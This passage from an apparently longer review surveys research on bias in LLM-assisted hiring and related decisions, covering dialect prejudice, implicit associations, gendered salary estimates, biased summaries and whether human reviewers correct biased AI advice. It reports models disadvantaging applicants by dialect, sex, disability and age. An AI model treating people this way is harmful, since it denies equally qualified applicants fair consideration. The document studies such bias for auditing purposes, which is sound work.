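A finding that a model showed no significant bias applies only to the model version, prompt and applications tested. An employer will have different criteria and applicants, and the developer may update the model. Gaebler and colleagues therefore recommend auditing each use separately.

A name-based audit also covers only part of what the law prohibits. Because both applicants have the same qualifications, it can detect disparate treatment based on the name, but it can miss a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages a group. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical system that deletes every name before judging the application. It would pass any name-based audit but could still react to other clues to identity, which call for different tests.

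A model biased in favour of a disadvantaged group can still create legal risk for an employer. US law prohibits treating applicants worse because of their race or sex, whichever group they belong to, so an employer using Llama-3.1-8B or Claude 3 Haiku as Gao and colleagues did could face complaints from white or male applicants.

A gap too small for an audit to detect can affect many people. The hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect a difference in shortlisting only if it was at least about 0.47 percentage points. Among a million applicants from one group, a gap of that size would mean about 4,700 interviews gained or lost because of a name.

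## Tests with other signals of identity and in other decisions

Besides a name, an application may contain other clues to identity, such as traces of dialect, a list of societies, an award for disabled students, or word choices such as "supportive" rather than "decisive". Researchers have tested how models react to several of these clues.

### Dialect

Sociolinguists study dialect prejudice by playing recordings of two dialects and asking listeners what the speakers are like. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method for language models. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammatical rules, and translations of the same tweets into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am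 so happy". They put each text into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word.

Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. When the only clue to a speaker's race was dialect, their strongest associations were all negative, and worse than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

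The models also linked speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court would decide a case this way. The conviction rates come mostly from GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which account for 36 of the 48 combinations of model version, text set and prompt, but the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended in the same direction.

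Hofmann and colleagues tested the models with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the results.

Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment changed the names in short biographies, and the other changed the dialect of short texts but not their content. All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable when the biography had a Black name, by 3.1 percentage points on average, but less likely when a self-introduction was in African American English, by 30.5 points.

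These results mean that a model can pass a name audit, or even favour Black names, and still disadvantage many Black applicants. They don't contradict the name audits, because the same models produced both sets of results.

The size of the dialect gap is less certain than its direction. The gap was measured on 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg wrote by systematically applying known features of the dialect, and a real applicant might use fewer of them in a cover letter. The models were also 77 points less likely to call the dialect texts professional in tone. Some employers would defend that as a judgment about formality, though Törnberg argues that such a judgment has no linguistic basis. That defence is weaker for the intelligence ratings, because 16 of the 19 models rated the dialect speakers as less intelligent.

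Dialect bias can increase when a model compares texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rate tweets from Hofmann and colleagues' pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The models showed more dialect bias when they saw both versions of a tweet together than when they rated each one alone, although other Llama models did not show this increase consistently. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias in either format when only names differed, but that result does not rule out dialect bias when a hotel owner asks a chatbot to rank sixty cover letters.

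Törnberg suggests that developers may have dealt with names but not dialect because a human checker can easily notice a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but not a reaction to grammar. Training data may matter too. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often prefer standard English. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require comparing models trained on different amounts of the dialect.

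### Implicit associations

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may sincerely support equality and still link some groups with bad qualities. The Implicit Association Test looks for such links by timing how quickly people sort words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, turned it into a prompt. The model receives two labels, such as "boy" and "girl", and a shuffled list of words, and must write one label after each word. For a test of science and gender, the score is

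share of science words labelled "boy" + share of humanities words labelled "girl" − 1.

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means it showed no overall tendency. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of seven science subjects and "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Among the health stereotypes, bias was stronger for disability and age than for mental illness or weight. GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on older tests that ask openly about groups. When a question gave too little information to single anyone out, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

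An association matters mainly if it affects decisions, so the researchers added a second test. Each model wrote short profiles of two people from different groups, then decided who should get which role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. The models also made unfavourable decisions about older managers and disabled people. The bias was weaker than in the word test. The models declined about a fifth of the tasks.

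The secretary result comes closest to a real conflict with the later name audits, which mostly found no preference or a slight one for Black names. But the model wrote the candidates' profiles itself, so their qualifications were not identical. It also had to give each candidate a different job, without any job requirements to match them to. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) suggests that the lack of requirements may matter. The models it tested gave skewed answers when asked to invent names for people in various occupations, but showed little or no bias on average when they compared candidates using a clear job description. Only one of the four models had significant gaps between names in those comparisons.

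In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They ran it with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
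|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four model families still had substantial bias. Reasoning cut it by more than two-thirds in GPT and Claude but made no significant difference in the others. The Claude result is better evidence of reasoning's effect, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Reasoning had no such effect on associations unrelated to social groups, which fits the idea that it helps a model detect stereotypes it was trained to avoid. Gao and colleagues had switched reasoning off where they could, so some models in their audit may have been more prone to bias than the versions employers use. However, Apsel and Jones tested only word associations, and less bias in those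 does not guarantee fairer hiring.

### Self-description and pay

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for each sex in six racial or ethnic groups. It kept work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, title, pronouns and a line about memberships and languages. It also changed a few descriptive phrases, because men and women often describe the same work differently. For example, a woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

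Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of $80,000, that is about $800 to $2,300 a year.

To separate the effect of identity from that of wording, the researchers also swapped the phrases in 300 of the résumés, giving some women the "male" wording and some men the "female" wording. The table shows how much each change raised the estimate in the ordinary recruiter role. The two effects add up to the total.

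| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | "Male" wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the expert role, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate significantly only for Llama, but the wording still raised it for all four models.

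In legal terms, the first column resembles disparate treatment and the second resembles disparate impact. A model that rewards "technical lead" applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule disadvantages women if they use such phrases less often. An employer could reply that a technical lead does earn more than a people manager. The experiment can't show whether that explains the result, because the researchers had an LLM write most of the phrases and did not check how people would understand them.

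Most models in Gao and colleagues' audit advanced women slightly more often than men. DeepSeek models favoured women for interviews in that audit but men in the pay study. The pay gap may arise because a model asked to estimate a salary is predicting what the market pays, and women earn less in that market. Even an accurate prediction of this kind could be unfair to use as an offer.

Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. On average, Asian résumé versions ranked highest and white and Native American versions lowest. When the researchers asked four models to identify the groups, the models recognised only 8% of the white versions and 48% of the Native American ones. The ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled any minority background, or the wording of its line about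 memberships.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) avoids part of this problem by adding cultural markers to an anonymised résumé and comparing it with a neutral copy. An unbiased model should therefore choose each version half the time.

### The wording of the advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of the job advertisement instead of the application. Six open-weight models small enough to run on an ordinary computer rated, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications, and the prompt stated their sex or race outright. Some advertisements welcomed underrepresented groups, while others asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style", phrases that can be code for a white, middle-class background.

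| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | Exclusionary advertisement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops as a penalty for candidates who are not white. But with the exclusionary wording, Black and white candidates scored almost the same, and every other group still scored slightly higher than white candidates. The wording mostly removed an advantage that candidates who are not white had with the inclusive advertisement. The same is largely true of sex. Advertisements full of words like "competitive" lowered women's average score from 7.53 to 6.72, but men averaged only 6.85 with the same advertisements.

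The results therefore agree with the many name audits in which models lean towards minority candidates, and they also show that the employer's own text can strengthen or weaken that preference. But stating a candidate's race outright makes the purpose of a test easy to guess, and small models may behave differently from the chatbots most managers use.

In a second task, the models played job-seekers and rated their interest in each post. When the wording was exclusionary, they did report less interest as Black characters (6.88) than as white ones (7.42). A model playing a role is poor evidence of what real applicants want, but the result could matter if people let AI agents choose which jobs they apply for.

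### Culture, disability and age

An interview reveals more about a person than a résumé does. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score anonymised transcripts of video interviews with 99 job-seekers in India and 95 in the UK. GPT-4o rated the UK transcripts 0.44 points higher for hireability than the Indian ones on a five-point scale, even after the researchers adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary and similar features. When they changed the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different sex, caste or region, they found no robust effect.

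The study gives a good reason to test for cultural bias, but it does not establish that the models react to culture rather than to names. All the Indian participants were university students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older, and the researchers did not adjust for age or work experience. Software also produced the transcripts, and it can make more mistakes with accents that are less common in its training data.

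Name audits miss bias against disabled applicants because a name cannot signal a disability. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it, even though an award should count in an applicant's favour. They also cite a review of field experiments which found that human employers discriminate against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. The evidence here on age bias in LLMs is thinner. It comes mainly from Bai and colleagues' word and role tests, which are weak evidence of how a model would treat a 60-year-old's actual résumé.

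An average can also hide unequal treatment. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found minimal average discrimination against minorities, but signs of productivity were weighed differently for different groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found something similar among human employers, who rewarded a stronger résumé much more when the applicant had a white-sounding name. These differences give applicants who benefit less from a qualification less reason to acquire it.

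If models share their biases, applicants also have fewer alternatives. Human employers vary widely in how much they discriminate, so an applicant rejected by one company may do better at the next. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models from ten providers using multiple-choice hiring questions. It estimates that 12.2% to 21.7% of applicants, depending on demographic group, would be excluded across the whole market. Those figures come from simulated choices, and real employers also differ in their prompts and requirements.

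### Summaries and decisions outside hiring

An LLM can influence a decision that a person makes. In an invented example, two social-care records are identical except that one is for a man and the other is for a woman. Both people are in their eighties, live alone, have fallen twice this year and get some help from a neighbour. An LLM shortens each ten-page file to two sentences. It mentions the falls in the man's summary, and in the woman's it writes that she manages at home with a neighbour's support. A manager with one care place left then gives it to the man.

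Everything in the two summaries is true. The manager read both carefully and made the decision, but the fact that would have changed it was missing. The model made no recommendations to audit, so an auditor would have to compare what the summaries leave out.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that changing signs of an applicant's race led to meaningful differences between résumé summaries more often than changing signs of sex did. In the study's ranking tests, however, some models were about as sensitive to changes unrelated to identity as to changes in signs of identity. Part of what looks like bias may therefore be general instability, which could still deprive someone of a job or a care place.

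Keita and colleagues also asked the models for a short recommendation of each candidate, like one a recruiter might send to a manager. The models generally used more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness when describing women. In the swapped résumés, most of this difference followed the applicant's own phrases, and changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a detectable effect. A recommendation can therefore repeat differences in how applicants describe themselves, and the manager may mistake these for the recruiter's own assessment.

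Identity can also affect what work people are given after hiring. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) found that in simulated software teams, candidates' pronouns and country influenced which tasks models gave them, even when their profiles described relevant expertise. People who repeatedly get less valued tasks may find it harder to get promoted.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of names in medicine or credit, but their tests could not show whether a model's output would change with the way a patient describes chest pain or a borrower explains a missed payment. Given the dialect results, researchers should test this by writing the same account in two dialects and comparing the urgency ratings or loan decisions.

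### Biases that models could add themselves

Models may also have biases that involve no prejudice about a real group, such as a preference for AI-written text. Rao and colleagues found that models gave lower scores to easily readable answers and to long sentences, so the best style combined difficult words with short sentences. Having a chatbot rewrite an answer could move it closer to that style, and would probably remove any trace of dialect. Applicants who use a chatbot would then have an advantage over equally qualified applicants who don't. To find out whether models favour AI-written text as such, researchers could have a human editor and an LLM rewrite the same answers and compare the scores.

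Models can also form stereotypes from their own early choices. The idea comes from a study of people, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske. They asked 1,310 people to recommend members of four invented groups for 20 kinds of job, and paid participants more when their recruits did well. In the simulation behind the experiment, every group had the same 90% chance of success in every job, but managers learned only about the people they hired.

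A simplified version shows how a stereotype can grow from this. Suppose a manager estimates a group's chance of success as

(successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2).

The estimate for a group with no hires starts at 1/2. If the first Tufa fails, the estimate for Tufas drops to 1/3, below that of every untried group. The manager then hires an Aima, who succeeds, and the estimate for Aimas rises to 2/3. The manager now has a reason to keep hiring Aimas and may never discover that the first Tufa was unlucky. Participants also carried lessons over to similar jobs, so a bad experience with a doctor could count against that doctor's group when they were hiring a vet. They ended up sorting equally able groups into different kinds of work. The effect was smaller when participants had less to lose by trying someone new.

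In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs in an experiment based on this kind of research, again with artificial groups that did not differ. The models sorted the groups into separate tasks, less fairly than human participants did, and newer and larger models did worse. The models could not have learned prejudice against these invented groups from their training text, so removing old stereotypes from a model would not prevent this bias.

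The hotel owner's chatbot avoids this problem as long as it starts each conversation afresh and is never told how the new receptionist performed. The risk arises when an AI agent hires repeatedly, stores the results and uses them to improve its choices. The name audits could not detect this risk because they gave models no feedback on earlier hires. An auditor would need to run the agent through a long series of hires and check whether it keeps hiring from every group.

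## Whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations

In many workplaces, a person reviews an AI's recommendation before it takes effect, so a biased model need not lead to a biased decision. Human review is the usual safeguard, partly because employers can keep the software they have bought and lawmakers can require a reviewer without defining a fair algorithm. Two of the hopes behind it, according to Corrêa's *Better together*, are that a person will correct the system's errors and biases and that someone will be answerable for the result. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

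Applicants also prefer that a human make the final decision. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human decided after seeing AI suggestions than if the AI decided alone. A right of appeal added 15.6 points, while a bias audit added only 6.8.

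*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, considers a human reviewer weak evidence of protection unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. The reviewer must also be willing to disagree with it. The information is hard to get because bias is a pattern across many decisions, and a reviewer usually sees one at a time. If a chatbot's five favourites for the hotel job are all men, the owner cannot tell whether they were the strongest applicants without reading the other 55 applications.

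### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The hotel owner would make this error by interviewing a poor candidate whom the chatbot ranked highly. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them, as the owner would by never opening the application of a good candidate whom the chatbot left out.

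Medicine offers a clear measurement because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among very experienced radiologists, but by less, from 82% to 46%.

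People also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This could make reviewers less likely to correct biased recommendations in hiring, where nobody can check whether a rejected candidate would have done well.

### Screening with a biased adviser

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring advice. Of 575 people recruited in the United States through an online research platform, 528 provided usable data, covering 1,526 screening tasks. Participants had four minutes per task to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview.

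Participants chose three of five candidates. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were all men, with names and memberships, such as a Black Student Union, that suggested their race. To make them about equally qualified, the researchers had asked other people to rate the work histories and kept the closest matches. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

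The researchers simulated the AI to set its bias. Participants did one task without advice, then three in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The moderate level copied the preferences of three real embedding models. At the severe level, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. High-status jobs, such as sales engineer, paid over $110,000 a year, and low-status ones, such as housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates.

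| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
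| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants chose about evenly between the groups when they received no advice or neutral advice, with no statistically significant differences between those two conditions. When the advice was biased, they chose the group the AI favoured up to about 90% of the time. They resisted severe bias a little, but when the bias was moderate, their rate of favouring white candidates did not differ significantly from the AI's.

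Participants had little to lose by following the advice, because the four main candidates were equally good and they needed some way to choose. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can decide a choice between equal candidates, but not that it would lead people to pass over a much better one. Still, hiring often involves choosing between similar candidates, and a reviewer who follows a biased tool every time will produce a workforce that reflects the tool's bias.

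Reviewers in a real office may be less careful than these results suggest, because the researchers excluded the 15% of the original 2,300 tasks in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. On the other hand, the participants were not professional recruiters, and they had only four minutes, although the researchers chose that limit to match the time pressure of real screening.

Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. When it was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people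 may resist a bias more easily when it is familiar. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Some participants took an implicit-association test, the timed word-sorting exercise described earlier, before they saw any résumés, and the others took it afterwards. Those who took it first selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, about 13% more often. This trend is promising, but the effect is not established. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so if the exercise helped, it may have done so simply by making them think about race.

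### Professionals who distrusted the AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Volunteers had already played the applicants, each spending five minutes adding up numbers and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

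One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The third group had two aids that companies often recommend: a display of how each characteristic had affected the grade, and a warning from the researchers that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

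Professionals using the generic AI followed its recommendations as often as those using the fair AI followed theirs. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those using the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

The professionals followed neither AI closely, so automation bias does not explain this well. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following either AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. A reviewer can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias, because the rejected recommendations may not be the biased ones. Some professionals also overrode the fair AI to choose the kinds of applicant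 they preferred, so review can add bias as well as remove it.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. The interviewees tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Explanations and independent first judgments

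*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct warning, a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. In the experiment, 48 Americans without special expertise decided whether to parole fictitious prisoners. They did this alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart. The gap between each participant's refusal rates for Black and white prisoners was smallest with the chart, and the researchers conclude that it made decisions fairer.

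But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. A gap based on few decisions is larger by chance alone. If every participant had ignored the files and tossed a fair coin, the average gaps would have looked like this:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap by race | Expected gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
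| AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The match is close enough that the chart may have had no effect on the gap. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the coin-toss figures make it hard to claim confidently that the chart reduced bias. Agreement with the AI fell from 58.9% to 56.6%, which was not a significant change, and participants found the version with the chart harder to use.

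*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation such as "strong customer service experience" doesn't save the hotel owner any work if the owner must still read every résumé to see which other applicants have it.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the AI's advice, for instance by asking for their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that this reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did, though mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people who had to think first also relied less on the AI when it was right.

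In the trial closest to a consequential decision, 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent, and *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts in a writing task with 214 people. A prompt about the AI's assumptions reduced overreliance most, but participants thought a different prompt was more helpful. Employers should therefore not choose between such measures by asking staff which they prefer.

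There is still a good argument for having hiring reviewers record a first judgment before they see the AI's list. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly across racial groups when they had no advice, and recording a judgment first could preserve that evenness. Employers could also compare reviewers' first and final choices to check whether changes made after seeing the list tended to favour one group. A separate trial is needed to test whether this reduces racial bias in hiring.

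### Recruiters at Jobindex

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each job. Since 2023, a system has offered them a list of 100 recommended candidates before they search. Recruiters examined the list for 37,070 jobs, usually adding candidates from their own searches, and skipped it for 21,695.

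Kaya and Bogers compared women's selection rate with men's, as a ratio in which 1 means parity.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
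| – of these, candidates from the recruiters' own searches | 0.876 |

The combination of AI and recruiter came closest to parity, and the recruiters' searches after they had seen the list produced the most balanced results. There was little sign that quality suffered, since candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the contacted group was more balanced.

Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry, so the comparison between 0.854 and 0.813 is unreliable. The AI's own top recommendations scored 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters examined the list, against 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs therefore probably differed by about 0.03 before recruiters got involved, while the apparent benefit of combining AI and recruiter is only 0.04.

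Comparing results within the same jobs avoids this problem. Where recruiters examined the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 among the AI's top recommendations to 0.791 among the people they contacted from it. This is the study's best evidence that reviewers corrected part of the AI's skew. It is weaker evidence that seeing the list improved their later searches, because nobody knows what the same recruiters would have found for those jobs without the list.

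The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, regardless of occupation. A month with many vacancies for electricians would therefore lower the ratio even if every recruiter were impartial. But recruiters also contacted men at a higher rate than women within 85% of the 87 job categories. In childcare, where most of the CVs were women's, the ratio was 0.73. The overall ratio of 0.854 passes the four-fifths rule of thumb, but there can still be large gaps in particular jobs. The study did not cover ethnicity or age. Kaya works for Jobindex.

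### Why the results differ

Jobindex hides names, photographs and sex in its search results, whereas participants in Wilson and colleagues' study saw names and those in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw sex and nationality. Hiding these details gives recruiters less to react to, and may also explain how they came to correct the AI. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software learned its skew from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the recruiters were correcting a bias that came from their profession's own earlier decisions.

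Expertise probably matters less than it seems. The professionals in Italy and Germany were experts too, and the AI's bias still affected their choices. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI and, with a good one, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. He calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Jobindex's recruiters do get regular feedback, because candidates can respond to each approach. The professionals in Italy and Germany said they lacked such feedback.

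Limited time is a more plausible explanation. For each job, Jobindex's recruiters saw an average of 106 CVs in their results and opened 24. When they used the AI's list, the ratio was 0.734 among the candidates they saw, 0.783 among those they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted, so the balance improved as they looked more closely. Kaya and Bogers also think that busy periods, when managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job, may explain why the ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test this directly.

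Jobindex's recruiters could also look beyond the AI's list. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the names on a shortlist cannot add a strong candidate whom the AI left out. Participants in both experiments could choose candidates whom the AI had not favoured, but only from among those they were given.

### Which reviews are a formality

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that they have two flaws. People mostly cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. A caseworker who approved a bad recommendation is an easier person to blame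 than the official who bought the system. In 2025 he added that reviewers often have tight schedules and many cases, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This takes longer than requiring a reviewer's signature, and it does not suit a hotel owner using a free chatbot. But the agency would have to produce the evidence while it can still decide not to buy the algorithm.

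The Jobindex results suggest that Green's first criticism is too broad if it covers every kind of review. Reviewers who read the underlying applications, have time to do so and can search beyond the AI's list seem to correct some bias, although the evidence comes from one company and covers only bias by sex. Hiding names is a sensible addition, but no one has isolated its effect at Jobindex. An independent first judgment is worth trying, though the psychiatric trial is a reason for caution. Quickly approving a shortlist does little to correct bias, even when the reviewer is an expert, and adding a warning or an explanation does not reliably change that.

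Employers cannot judge their review process only by how often people overrule the AI. A rate near zero is suspicious, but a high rate isn't necessarily good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who went against a recommendation system more often made worse hires on average. The paper recommends comparing decisions made by people working alone with those made by people who see a prediction, with and without supporting evidence, and checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

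The hotel owner can't run that experiment, but could read ten randomly chosen applications from the 55 rejected. If the chatbot had wrongly rejected five strong candidates, the owner would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per application, the check would take ten minutes.

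## Evidence from systems in use

At Jobindex, recruiters chose when to use the AI's list. Field experiments instead assign real applicants at random to a process with or without AI and compare the outcomes.

### Interviews by an AI voice

The largest such experiment took place in the Philippines between March and June 2025. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the study, run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large American and European companies. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The agent, which used an LLM to compose its questions, said at the start that it was an AI and followed the recruiters' usual interview guide. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and the applicant's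 test scores, and decided whom to hire.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

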